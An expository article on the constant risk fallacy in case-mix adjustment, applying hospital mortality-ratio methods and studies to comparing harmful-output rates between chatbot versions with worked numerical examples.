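# The constant risk fallacy in case-mix adjustment of AI harm rates

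## What case-mix adjustment does and what it assumes

Case-mix adjustment is a family of statistical methods for comparing rates of a bad outcome between two groups whose members faced different risks to begin with. Hospitals use it to compare death rates, because a hospital that admits older and sicker patients will have a higher death rate even if its care is excellent. AI developers have the same problem when they compare rates of harmful output between two versions of a model, because the two versions rarely receive the same requests.

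In a hypothetical case, a developer replaces version 1 of a chatbot with version 2, and reviewers grade 100,000 responses from each. They find 280 harmful responses from version 1 and 352 from version 2, so the raw rate rises by about a quarter, from 2.8 to 3.52 per 1,000. Over the same months, the chatbot gained users in South Africa, and requests in Zulu grew from 10% to 30% of traffic. Version 1's harm rate was five times as high in Zulu as in English. The raw rates alone don't show whether the model got worse or received riskier requests.

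The *harm rate* is the share of requests, or of audited responses, for which reviewers or an automated grader judge the model's output harmful. The *case mix* is the make-up of the requests a version receives, by language, task, type of attack and so on. A *risk factor* is a recorded feature of a request that is associated with a higher or lower harm rate. A *stratum* is a group of requests that have the same value for every risk factor. With language as the only risk factor, the example has two strata.

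| Stratum | Version 1 responses | Version 1 harms | Rate per 1,000 | Version 2 responses | Version 2 harms | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 180 | 2.0 | 70,000 | 112 | 1.6 |
| Zulu | 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 240 | 8.0 |
| All | 100,000 | 280 | 2.8 | 100,000 | 352 | 3.52 |

Version 2's rate is exactly a fifth lower in both languages. Its overall rate is higher only because more of its requests fall in the riskier stratum. With two strata, this is visible without a statistical method. But a real audit might cross forty languages with a dozen tasks and a list of attack methods. That makes thousands of strata, many of them nearly empty, which then have to be summarized in one number.

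### Indirect and direct standardisation

*Indirect standardisation* starts from a set of reference rates, one per stratum. Here version 1's rates will serve. The analyst multiplies each reference rate by the number of requests that version 2 received in that stratum and adds up the products. The sum is the number of harms to expect if version 2 were exactly as risky as the reference. Dividing the harms actually counted by this expected number gives the *observed-to-expected ratio*:

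O/E = (Σ n_s p_s) / (Σ n_s r_s)

Here n_s is the number of requests in stratum s, p_s is the version's harm rate there, r_s is the reference rate, and Σ is the sum over all strata. For version 2, the expected harms are 70,000 × 0.002 + 30,000 × 0.010 = 440. The reviewers counted 352, so O/E is 0.80, which means version 2 produced a fifth fewer harms than version 1 would have produced on the same traffic.

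Hospitals call this ratio the *standardised mortality ratio* (SMR), which is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, often multiplied by 100. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, call it the dominant measure in hospital quality assessment. The expected deaths often come from a regression rather than a table. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, describe a simple method. A logistic regression is fitted to pooled data from all the hospitals to predict each patient's probability of death from their characteristics. A hospital's expected deaths are the sum of the predicted probabilities for its patients.

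*Direct standardisation* works the other way round. It keeps each version's own rates and applies them to one fixed mix:

directly standardised rate = Σ w_s p_s

The weights w_s are the strata's shares of a reference mix. They add up to 1 and stay the same for every version. If the reference mix is version 1's traffic, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and version 2's standardised rate is 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 8.0 = 2.24 per 1,000, against 2.8 for version 1. The ratio is again 0.80. With an even split between the languages, the rates would be 4.8 for version 2 and 6.0 for version 1, which gives the same ratio.

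The methods differ in which population's requests they describe. In *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, Keiding and Clayton (2015) explain that indirect standardisation targets the study population (version 2's actual traffic, in the example), while direct standardisation targets the standard population. *Models and methods for analysing clustered recurrent hospitalisations* notes that an O/E is more intuitive and describes the patients a facility actually treats, while directly standardised measures are comparable with one another but refer to a patient mix that the facility may never see.

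Direct standardisation also needs a rate in every stratum. Nicholl and colleagues tried it on 146 English hospitals with a model of over 5,000 case-mix combinations, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients. In their example of the problem this causes, one hospital has death rates of 20, 10 and 20 per 100 among children, adults and the elderly. A second hospital admits no children, and its rates for adults and the elderly are a fifth higher, at 12 and 24. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the first hospital scores 15 and the second scores only 12, because the second hospital's sum leaves out the 25% weight for children. A model version with no audited traffic in some language would get the same undeserved credit. This is probably a large part of the appeal of O/E, which needs only reference rates for the strata a version served.

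### The constant risk condition

Both methods gave 0.80 for the chatbot, and direct standardisation gave it with either set of weights. The agreement comes from a property of the figures: version 2's rate is 0.8 times version 1's in English and also 0.8 times version 1's in Zulu. This is *constant risk*. Stated exactly:

p_s / r_s = c, with the same c in every stratum

This condition means that the risk factor multiplies risk by the same amount in both versions. Zulu carries five times the risk of English in version 1 (10.0 against 2.0) and in version 2 (8.0 against 1.6). When the condition holds, c × r_s can replace p_s in both formulas. O/E becomes (Σ n_s c r_s) / (Σ n_s r_s), which equals c, and the directly standardised rate becomes c times the reference's standardised rate. The mix cancels out, so c describes the version on any traffic.

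Now suppose that version 2 had left the English rate at 2.0 per 1,000 and halved the Zulu rate to 5.0. It would have produced 140 + 150 = 290 harms against 440 expected, an O/E of 0.66. Direct standardisation to version 1's mix would give 2.3 per 1,000 against 2.8, a ratio of 0.82. Each ratio is correct for its own traffic mix. They differ because O/E is an average of the stratum ratios p_s / r_s, weighted by each stratum's share of the expected harms, and Zulu accounts for about two thirds of the expected harms on the new traffic. Statisticians call a departure from constant risk an *interaction*, meaning that the factor's effect differs between versions. When there is an interaction, the model's measured improvement depends on the traffic mix, so no single ratio describes it.

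Roessler and colleagues worked out when a shift in the mix leaves O/E alone. Moving requests from stratum l to stratum k changes nothing only if

p_k − p_l = (r_k − r_l) × O/E

If risk is constant, moving patients between any two strata leaves the SMR unchanged. Performing exactly as expected in those two strata is generally not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital matches the reference in two groups of patients, with death rates of 0.2 and 0.1, but has a death rate of 0.2 instead of the expected 0.15 in a third group of five patients. If 20 patients move from the first group to the second, the hospital's SMR rises from 1.05 to 1.09 although its care is the same. The move lowers the total number of expected deaths, so the excess deaths in the third group are larger relative to that total.

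An O/E that uses version 1's rates as the reference fairly compares versions 1 and 2 on version 2's traffic, whether or not risk is constant. But comparing version 2's O/E with version 3's can mislead, because each is calculated on different traffic. The statistician Udny Yule saw this in 1934; Roessler and colleagues quote his verdict that indirect standardisation "is only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". Nicholl and colleagues give an example of two hospitals with identical death rates, 80% for high-risk patients and 20% for low-risk ones, where the national rates are 90% and 10%. The hospital with 40% high-risk patients gets an SMR of 105 and the one with 30% gets 112. The SMRs differ even though risk is constant between the two hospitals, because the hospitals' rates are not proportional to the national ones, which a comparison of SMRs also requires.

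The assumption is easier to miss in a regression. An analyst who fits a single model to both versions, with one term for version and one for language, has assumed that language has the same effect in both, but nothing in the output shows this. Keiding and Clayton regard indirect standardisation itself as dependent on an implicit model, and as a forerunner of modern regression adjustment. Nicholl and colleagues say that the choice of risk model is probably more important than the choice of standardisation method.

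### Difference, ratio or odds

The definition above uses ratios, and a factor's effect can be constant as a ratio but vary as a difference. In the original example, version 2 cuts harms by 0.4 per 1,000 in English and by 2.0 per 1,000 in Zulu, a reduction five times as large.

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which covers trials that test two treatments at once, gives the usual measures of interaction. They also apply here, with version and language in place of the two treatments. On the difference scale, the interaction is the new Zulu rate minus the new English rate, minus the old Zulu rate, plus the old English rate: 8.0 − 1.6 − 10.0 + 2.0 = −1.6 per 1,000, where zero would mean no interaction. On the ratio scale, the interaction for the same data is the new Zulu rate times the old English rate, divided by the product of the other two rates: (8.0 × 2.0) / (1.6 × 10.0)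 = 1, which means no interaction.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that whenever two things both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these two scales. So if a new version and language both affect the harm rate, risk cannot be constant on both scales, and anyone who claims constant risk has to say which scale they mean.

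Logistic regression uses a third scale, the odds, which are the probability of a harm divided by the probability of no harm, p / (1 − p). When harms are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds nearly equal the rate. In the chatbot example, the ratio of the new odds to the old is 0.800 in English and 0.798 in Zulu, so assuming a constant rate ratio is nearly the same as assuming a constant odds ratio.

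For common harms, the odds ratio differs from the ratio of rates. Suppose testers attack both versions and record the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that draw a response judged harmful. Their success rate against version 1 is 20% in English and 80% in Zulu; against version 2, it is 16% and 64%. The ratio of rates is 0.8 in both languages, but the odds ratio is 0.76 in English and 0.44 in Zulu, so an analyst using logistic regression would find a strong interaction between version and language. *Distributional interaction* traces the gap between the two measures to the baseline risk, the strength of the separate effects and the size of the interaction on the ratio scale. A constant ratio can also be impossible when rates are high. If a version raised the English success rate from 20% to 30%, the same proportional rise in Zulu would take 80% to 120%. The choice between ratio and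 odds therefore hardly matters for ordinary traffic, but for attack tests it can determine whether an interaction appears.

### Nicholl's fallacy

In *Case‐mix adjustment in non‐randomised observational evaluations*, the health services researcher Jon Nicholl (2007) named the mistake of adjusting as if risk were constant when it is not the *constant risk fallacy*. He was writing about non-randomised studies that compare different places, or the same place at different times, to judge a new service or a technology that is still changing. An AI model released in successive versions is a good example of such a technology. Other researchers had found that adjustment sometimes increased bias, and Nicholl offered the fallacy as one explanation.

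His example is education, which health researchers often adjust for because people with more schooling tend to have better health. The number of people with higher education in the United Kingdom had quadrupled in the twenty years before he wrote, so degree holders had become a much larger and more varied group. The risk associated with having a degree may therefore have changed. If so, a model that gives degrees the same effect throughout will adjust wrongly for at least part of that time. He makes the same point about car ownership, which can mean different things in different places as well as at different times. A household without a car in a remote village may be poor, while one in a big city may simply have a good bus service.

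Degrees and cars are proxies for whatever really affects health, and Nicholl considered adjustment by proxies especially prone to the fallacy. The language of a request looks like a proxy too, plausibly for how much safety training the model had in that language. A developer can change that training from one version to the next while the label "Zulu" stays the same, so even reference rates that fit well can go out of date. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a paper on tracking clinical outcomes, warns that risk models have a limited "shelf life" because changes in practice can quickly move a high-risk group to a different level of risk.

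This problem is separate from the better-known weakness of case-mix adjustment, that it can only account for recorded factors. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* discusses both errors. The constant risk fallacy is ignoring risk relationships that are not constant, and the "case-mix adjustment fallacy" is attributing whatever variation remains after adjustment to quality of care.

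In the chatbot example, an unrecorded factor could raise the Zulu harm rate with no change in the model. Suppose both versions respond harmfully to 5 in every 1,000 ordinary Zulu requests and to 55 in every 1,000 Zulu attacks, and nobody records which requests are attacks. If attacks go from 10% to 20% of Zulu requests, the Zulu harm rate rises from 10 to 15 per 1,000. Recording attacks and splitting the stratum would fix this. The constant risk fallacy can occur even when no data are missing. In the version that halved the Zulu rate, an adjustment that gives Zulu its old fivefold risk will be wrong even if the developer has recorded every relevant factor correctly. Recording more factors does not fix that, and each added factor brings another effect that has to stay constant. The two problems are hard to tell apart from the harm counts alone, since the unrecorded rise in attacks would also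 look like a change in the effect of language.

Nicholl argued that missing factors could not account for a bias that grew with adjustment. That seems too strong, because the bias can grow when two factors push the comparison in opposite directions and the data contain only one of them. Adjusting for that factor removes the effect that was offsetting the other. His practical advice to examine the interactions between risk factors and groups before making any adjustment does not depend on this argument.

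## What hospital comparisons found

Nicholl set out to explain a finding from a test of case-mix adjustment against randomised trials. Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups start with similar risks and can be compared without adjustment. Deeks, Dinnes and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies*, took patient data from two large trials, one in stroke and one in carotid artery surgery. They selected patients by treatment, hospital and period to build artificial non-randomised studies in which the groups no longer matched. They could then check how far each artificial study's result was from the randomised result, and whether adjustment brought it closer.

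The mismatched groups produced errors large enough that a study could report a significant benefit or harm that did not exist. Deeks and colleagues tried four methods of adjustment, and none removed the bias adequately. Logistic regression increased it on average. Propensity scores, which balance the groups on each patient's estimated chance of being treated, did better but were still inadequate in most situations. Deeks and colleagues found adjustment adequate only when a single factor determined who ended up in which group, which they considered unrealistic.

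They suggested that the increase came from errors in the recorded risk factors or a quirk of the odds ratio, and did not attribute it to non-constant risk. Suppose a drug halves the odds of death for both mild and severe patients, who are equal in number. If 20% of mild and 80% of severe patients die without the drug, 11% and 67% die with it. Pooling the patients gives death rates of 50% without the drug and 39% with it, an odds ratio of 0.64 instead of 0.5, even though the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of patients. An adjusted odds ratio can therefore differ from a trial's unadjusted one without either being wrong. The study shows that adjustment can take a comparison further from the randomised answer, but the constant risk fallacy is only one possible cause.

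### Four English hospitals

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) looked directly for the fallacy in the SMR that the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London had developed for English hospitals. An associated organisation, Dr Foster Intelligence, published the results in the national press every year as a measure of safety and quality. The unit's risk model used age, sex, deprivation, diagnosis, emergency admission, previous emergency admissions, palliative care and the Charlson index, which scores a patient's other serious illnesses (*comorbidity*).

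The paper opens with an invented example in which a comorbidity score runs from 0 to 6 and each extra point doubles the odds of death. Hospitals A and B each admit 1,000 patients at every score, give the same care and have 1,500 deaths. Hospital A records the scores correctly, but Hospital B misses some illnesses, so many of its patients appear healthier than they are.

| Recorded score | Expected death rate | Patients in A | Expected deaths in A | Patients in B | Expected deaths in B |
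|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 2,283 | 46 |
| 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 1,483 | 59 |
| 2 | 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 1,184 | 95 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,000 | 140 | 850 | 119 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,000 | 250 | 600 | 150 |
| 5 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 160 |
| 6 | 57% | 1,000 | 570 | 200 | 114 |
| All | | 7,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 743 |

Hospital A had 1,500 observed deaths and 1,500 expected deaths, for an SMR of 100. Hospital B had 1,500 observed and 743 expected, for an SMR of 202. Adjustment made Hospital B look twice as deadly as Hospital A, although the two were identical and the raw comparison was fair.

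This breaks the constant risk condition because the same recorded score can carry a different risk of death in B than in A. The patients recorded at 0 in B include many who are sicker, so about 6.6% of the group die instead of 2%. Patients recorded at 6 are scored correctly, and 57% of them die, as expected. Each recorded point therefore multiplies the odds of death by about 1.6 in B, compared with 2.0 in A. If every hospital missed illnesses to the same extent, the adjustment would be incomplete but still better than none.

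Non-constant risk can also occur when the records are accurate. Some hospitals admit many "walking wounded" as emergencies, while others treat them and send them home. Emergency patients at the first kind of hospital are therefore less ill on average, but the risk model assigns them the usual emergency risk, which lowers that hospital's SMR. To spot vulnerable factors, Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. The comorbidity score might change, unlike the patient's age. The same question applies to labels on AI requests when the labelling changes between versions.

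They ran the test on data from four hospitals in the West Midlands with SMRs from 88 to 143. The data covered 96,948 admissions in the year from April 2005, 126,695 in the following year and 62,639 in April to October 2007. For each risk factor, they checked whether its effect at each hospital differed from its effect in the national model.

| Risk factor | Periods with a significant interaction | Change in the odds of death beyond the national model |
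|---|---|---|
| Sex | None | – |
| Deprivation | None | – |
| Age | Second | 1% higher per ten years |
| Previous emergency admissions | Second | 6% to 10% higher per admission at the three high-SMR hospitals |
| Charlson index | First and second | From 8% lower to 7% higher per point |
| Primary diagnosis | All three | Varied across 56 diagnosis groups |
| Emergency admission | All three | 38% to 355% higher |

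The Charlson figures are individually small but add up over the whole scale to odds 50% higher at one extreme and 39% lower at the other. Uneven recording of diagnoses is a credible explanation. University Hospital North Staffordshire, which had the lowest SMR, recorded the most diagnoses per admission and had the highest average Charlson index, at 1.54, compared with about 1 or less at the other three hospitals. Yet its emergency admissions, lengths of stay and raw death rate did not suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over time, the interaction shrank, and by the third period it was no longer significant. But the third period had only about half as many admissions as the second, so the loss of significance is weaker evidence than the shrinking.

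The emergency result is much larger and harder to explain. The largest deviation was at Mid Staffordshire in the second period, where the odds ratio for emergency admission was 4.55 times the one in the national model. All the deviations were upward, which may partly be because the national model understated emergency risk in general. Mohammed and colleagues attribute the differences to admission policy. They found that 10.4% to 20.4% of emergency patients, depending on the hospital and year, went home or died on the day they arrived. Across the four hospitals, the death rate was 46 per 1,000 for these patients and 107 per 1,000 for emergency patients who stayed longer.

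But those figures are too close together to explain the result. Applying the two death rates to a hospital with 10.4% same-day patients gives 101 deaths per 1,000 emergencies. A hospital with 20.4% would have 95, about 6% fewer. Hospitals may also have differed in how readily they admitted less serious cases overnight, but the same-day figures cannot show this.

Another possibility is that some hospitals treated emergencies worse than others. In that case the SMR should rise, and the interaction reflects poor care rather than faulty adjustment. Campbell, Jacques and colleagues (2012) point out in *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* that Mid Staffordshire did have poor care. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method can separate these explanations, and they describe choosing between them as detective work. They still call the Charlson index and emergency admission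 "unsafe" for adjustment. Their case seems good for the Charlson index but incomplete for emergency admission. They also asked for a replication in more hospitals, since a study of four in one region can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Readmissions and heart attacks

*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* reported on 418,566 admissions of 240,662 patients to six Dutch hospitals over five years. The SMR was 127 for patients admitted only once and 35 for those admitted more than 20 times. The hospitals also had very different shares of these frequent patients, who accounted for 9% of admissions at the hospital with the lowest overall SMR and 0.6% at two of the others.

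However, much of the fall from 127 to 35 comes from how the study groups patients. A patient admitted 21 times must have survived the first 20 admissions, so this group is bound to have a low death rate per admission. The same researchers also grouped admissions by whether they were a patient's first, second, third and so on, which doesn't depend on what happened to the patient later. The SMRs then all lay between 90 and 99, so the risk model fitted well. Hospitals' different readmission habits may still distort their SMRs, but the range from 127 to 35 makes the evidence for non-constant risk look much stronger than it is.

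Comendeiro-Maaløe, Estupiñán-Romero and colleagues (2020) used a cleaner grouping in *Acknowledging the role of patient heterogeneity in hospital outcome reporting*. They analysed 46,875 heart attack admissions to 107 hospitals in Denmark, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden, and asked whether the choice of hospital mattered more for the 6,314 patients who also had heart failure. For two similar patients at two randomly chosen hospitals, their measure is the odds of death at the riskier hospital divided by the odds at the safer one. The median of this ratio was 1.42 for patients without heart failure and 1.69 for patients with it. A model that let the hospital effect differ between the two groups also fitted the data better.

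The researchers add that hospitals' results for the two groups showed no agreement, with a score of −0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score may not support that claim, because they compared each hospital's effect on patients without heart failure with the *extra* effect for patients who had it. A hospital could be equally bad for both groups and have no extra effect. The difference between 1.42 and 1.69 doesn't depend on this comparison, though uneven recording of heart failure could have contributed to that difference.

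### How far the ratios move

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) of the Dr Foster Unit replied to Mohammed and colleagues in *Monitoring mortality*. They accepted that recording errors affect SMRs but argued that the size of the effect is what matters. They called the example of hospitals A and B extreme and artificial.

They have a point, though more about the strength of the score than about the under-recording. Hospital B's average recorded score is 1.7 instead of 3.0, a fall of 43%, and the averages at the three real hospitals with high SMRs were at least roughly a third below North Staffordshire's. The strength of the score matters because misrecording a weaker risk factor distorts the comparison less. In the example, the death rate climbs from 2% at the bottom of the scale to 57% at the top, whereas Campbell and colleagues found 2% for English patients with a Charlson score of 0 and 15%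 for those above 5.

*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2011 analysis of real hospitals by Bottle, Jarman and Aylin, who also wrote the reply. In that analysis, leaving comorbidity out of the model changed the SMR by more than 5 points in only 16% of hospital trusts. This is reassuring for most hospitals, but it measures the fallacy only indirectly, because dropping comorbidity removes its useful adjustment along with any bias, and the two effects may partly cancel. The figure also doesn't apply to emergency admission, where the interactions were far larger.

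Whether 5 points is small depends on the size of the differences in care that the SMR is supposed to detect. Lilford and Pronovost (2010), in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, estimate that about one hospital death in 20 is preventable. They combine an American finding that 0.25% of admissions ended in an avoidable death with an assumed death rate of 5%. On that estimate, an average hospital that prevented every preventable death would lower its SMR from 100 to 95, so a 5-point error would be as large as the whole gap between average and perfect care. Lilford, who also co-wrote the four-hospital study, thinks that SMRs should not be used to punish or reward hospitals at all.

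There is some evidence that hospital comparisons can stay mostly accurate even when risk factors are recorded very poorly. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospitals' coded data with patients' charts. For the typical risk factor, the codes identified only about half of the patients who had it. Yet when the researchers identified sepsis patients from the charts and took only the risk factors from the codes, hospitals' adjusted death rates had a correlation of 0.91 with rates based entirely on charts. When they also identified sepsis patients from the codes, the correlation fell to 0.09. In this case, misidentifying sepsis patients distorted the comparison far more than misrecording their risk factors. Even with a correlation of 0.91, an individual hospital's rate can be far off, and sepsis is only one condition.

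Campbell and colleagues' 2012 paper did not test for the constant risk fallacy, though its results are easy to misread as evidence against it. Campbell and colleagues, who included Nicholl, developed a new English measure, the summary hospital mortality index, from 36.5 million admissions to 146 general and 72 specialist trusts. They reported little evidence that interaction terms changed hospitals' relative values by much, and no hospital's index moved by more than 5% when they added an interaction between age and comorbidity. That interaction let comorbidity carry a different risk for patients over 65, but the fallacy concerns whether it carries a different risk in different hospitals. They say they could not test for that because they had left hospitals out of the risk model so that it would not absorb the effects of poor care.

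The same paper measured the effect of type of admission and comorbidity, the two factors that Mohammed and colleagues had called unsafe. Adding them to a model with only age and sex raised the index by at least 5% at about 12 of the larger hospitals and lowered it by at least 5% at about 23. Adding deprivation or previous emergency admissions changed no hospital's index by that much. Leaving out type of admission and comorbidity would avoid their bias but also remove most of the index's adjustment for how ill patients were.

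### The same hospitals over time

Jacques and colleagues used the new index to ask whether English hospitals had improved between 2005 and 2010. Comparing hospitals over time is closer to comparing versions of an AI model than comparing different hospitals is. They fitted one risk model to the whole period, so each risk factor kept the same weight. The index fell from 112 to 85, a drop of 24%.

The raw death rate fell by only 15%, from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions. The rest of the drop in the index came from a rise in expected deaths, from 3.9 to 4.5 per 100. Patients appeared sicker in the records. The share with a recorded comorbidity had grown from 26% to 35%, which Jacques and colleagues thought was mostly due to better recording. When they took comorbidity out of the model, the index fell by 18% instead of 24%, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement depended on that factor.

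Adjusting for age and emergency admission may also have inflated the measured improvement. The average patient was slightly older by the end, which raised expected deaths, but death rates in the general population had fallen by about 10%, so patients of a given age were probably at lower risk than before. Emergencies had grown from 75% to 78% of admissions, and much of the growth may have been in short stays by less seriously ill patients. Jacques and colleagues still concluded that part of the improvement was real. Separate audits of heart attacks, strokes, hip fractures and other conditions had also found falling death rates.

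Changes in recording can affect a single diagnosis in the same way. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* found that a change in how English hospitals coded sepsis altered the expected death rate for patients with that diagnosis, which in turn altered the trends at individual hospitals. Roessler and colleagues also note that some changes in SMRs over time have come mainly from changes in expected deaths rather than actual deaths. An analyst can check for this by plotting expected and actual deaths separately.

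### When an interaction matters

The most systematic work on size is by Varewyck, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2015), in *On the practice of ignoring center-patient interactions in evaluating hospital performance*. They worked out the error that results from fitting a model without interactions when the hospitals' true effects do differ between patients. For a directly standardised rate and a simple linear model with one risk factor, it is:

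error = (hospital's average value of the factor − overall average) × (factor's effect at the hospital − weighted average effect)

If a hospital's patients are five years older than average, and each year of age adds 0.2 percentage points more risk there than elsewhere, its standardised death rate will be 1 percentage point too high. If its patients are of average age, the error is zero, however much the effect of age differs from that elsewhere. The error is therefore large only when both the interaction and the difference in case mix are large.

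They then checked this against the Swedish stroke register, using data on 249,414 patients from 90 hospitals. The effects of age and time to hospital both differed significantly between hospitals. But allowing for these differences changed the directly standardised death rate by more than 1 percentage point at no more than two hospitals. The largest change was 2.8 points, compared with an overall death rate of about 13%. Indirectly standardised results never changed by more than 0.4 points. More than half of the patients had no recorded time to hospital, so the researchers ran the analysis both without those patients and with estimated times, and the changes were small either way. Lindmark, van Rompaye and colleagues (2016), in *The Importance of Integrating Clinical Relevance and Statistical Significance*, also left interactions out of their comparison of Swedish stroke units, saying their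 conclusions were robust to them.

Stroke care is a favourable case because ambulances mostly take patients to the nearest hospital and treatment follows well-defined guidelines, so neither the patients nor the effects vary much between hospitals. Varewyck and colleagues expected larger errors for planned surgery, where patients can choose their hospital. They also assumed no unmeasured differences between patients and treated each interaction as a real difference in performance. Their analysis therefore provides little evidence about differences in how hospitals record the same illness, which were the best-supported problem in the English study.

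The errors in the indirectly standardised results may not be as small for AI either. They are small for hospitals partly because the expected rate averages over many hospitals, whose errors tend to cancel. A comparison of two model versions has no such average. The case mix can also vary much more than it did between Swedish stroke units. In the chatbot example, the Zulu share of traffic tripled. Both terms in the formula are specific to one risk factor in one comparison, so a developer has to measure them again for each new version.

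## How a changing effect misleads an adjusted comparison

An invented example shows how far adjusted comparisons can disagree when a factor's effect changes. A chatbot receives requests in English and in one other language, L. Version 1 responds harmfully to 1 in 10,000 English requests and 10 in 10,000 requests in L. For version 2, the developer adds safety training in L but makes the model less cautious in English, and the rates become 2 in 10,000 for English and 4 in 10,000 for L. The risk in L therefore falls from ten times the English risk to twice the English risk. L's share of requests also grows from 10% to 40%.

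| | Share of L | English harms per 10,000 | L harms per 10,000 | All harms per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Version 2 | 40% | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

The raw rate rises by 47%, so version 2 looks worse. Indirect standardisation makes version 2 look 39% safer, because version 1 would have had a rate of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 on version 2's traffic, giving an O/E of 2.8 / 4.6 = 0.61. Direct standardisation to version 1's traffic makes version 2 look 16% worse, because its rate on that traffic would have been 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 against version 1's 1.9, a ratio of 1.16.

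All three calculations are correct, but the two adjusted ratios weight the languages differently. L accounts for 87% of the expected harms on the new traffic but only 53% of version 1's harms on the old traffic, so the doubling in English counts for much more on the old traffic. O/E applies to the new mix, so going back to version 1 today would raise the harm rate from 2.8 to 4.6, even though version 2 would have been slightly worse for the users of a few months ago.

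The mistake is to treat either ratio as a property of version 2 itself. English requests had become twice as risky, but an O/E of 0.61 could be read as meaning that requests in general had become safer. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, the statistician Kilpatrick showed in 1962 that the SMR is the best estimate of a ratio when that ratio is the same in every stratum. He warned that unless the ratios are checked for similarity, conclusions "may apply to none of the individuals studied".

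A regression can give yet another answer. Suppose reviewers audit equal numbers of responses from each version, and an analyst fits a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, with one term for version and one for language. This model assumes that the risk in L relative to English is the same in both versions, and the fitted value is 3.9 times. The fitted harm rate is 12% lower in version 2 for both languages. For English, it falls from about 1.5 to 1.3 harms per 10,000, although the actual rate rose from 1 to 2.

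That estimate also depends on how many responses the reviewers audit from each version. The ratio approaches 0.61 if they audit far more from version 1, because its rates then dominate the fit, and 1.16 if they audit far more from version 2. Changing the audit sizes can therefore turn an apparent improvement into an apparent deterioration, even when both models and the traffic stay the same.

### The break-even share

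Version 2 is worse than version 1 when 10% of requests are in L and better when 40% are, so their overall rates must be equal at some share in between. If s is the share of requests in L, version 1's overall rate is 1 + 9s and version 2's is 2 + 2s. These are equal when 7s = 1, so the *break-even share* is one in seven, or about 14%.

| Share of L | Version 1 | Version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
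| 0% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.16 |
| 14.3% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

For any two strata where one rate rises and the other falls:

break-even share of the improved stratum = rise / (rise + fall)

Here the rate rises by 1 in English and falls by 6 in L, so the versions break even when L makes up 1 / (1 + 6) of traffic. If both rates had fallen, version 2 would be better on any mix of traffic. With more than two strata, many mixes break even, but an analyst can calculate the break-even share for one language by keeping the others in fixed proportion.

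The break-even share is more useful than a single ratio because a developer can compare it with the traffic they expect, but it can be very uncertain. In an audit of 100,000 version 1 responses, only 10,000 would be in L, and reviewers would expect to find 10 harms there. A count of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 6 to 14 per 10,000. If the true rate were 6 and the other three rates were exact, the break-even share would be one in three. If it were 14, the share would be one in eleven, and version 2 would be slightly better even on the old traffic, where L's share is 10%. Version 2 is therefore better at a 40% share at both ends of that range, but worse at a 10% share only at the lower end.

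### Splitting the raw change

The raw rate rose by 0.9 per 10,000, and a developer will want to know how much of that came from the traffic and how much from the model. Let a_s and b_s be the old and new shares of stratum s, with r_s and p_s the old and new harm rates as before. The change splits into three parts:

- mix, at the old rates: Σ (b_s − a_s) r_s = 4.6 − 1.9 = 2.7
- stratum rates, at the old mix: Σ a_s (p_s − r_s) = 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3
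- interaction of the two: Σ (b_s − a_s)(p_s − r_s) = −2.1

The interaction part is large because L's share grew by 0.3 while its rate fell by 6, which contributes −1.8. The other −0.3 comes from English, whose rate rose as its share shrank.

This is a form of *Kitagawa's decomposition*, which the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that she gave both a three-part version and a two-part version without an interaction term. The two-part version multiplies each change in share by the average of the old and new rates, and each change in rate by the average of the old and new shares, which gives half of the interaction to each part. The calculation requires only the shares and rates of the strata, so a developer can do it without giving an outside analyst any individual requests.

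Other two-part splits assign the interaction differently. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes one that first changes the mix while keeping the old rates, then changes the rates at the new mix. An analyst could equally well change the rates first.

| Method | Mix | Stratum rates | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts | 2.7 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 0.9 |
| Two parts, averaged | 1.65 | −0.75 | – | 0.9 |
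| Mix first, then rates | 2.7 | −1.8 | – | 0.9 |
| Rates first, then mix | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.9 |

A developer would naturally take the part attributed to stratum rates as the model's contribution, but its sign depends on the method. It is −1.8 when weighted by the new mix, as in O/E, and 0.3 when weighted by the old mix. Kitagawa's method averages the two mixes, which puts 25% of requests in L. That is past the break-even share, so the result is negative. Treating the two periods evenly doesn't make 25% a more relevant mix than 10% or 40%.

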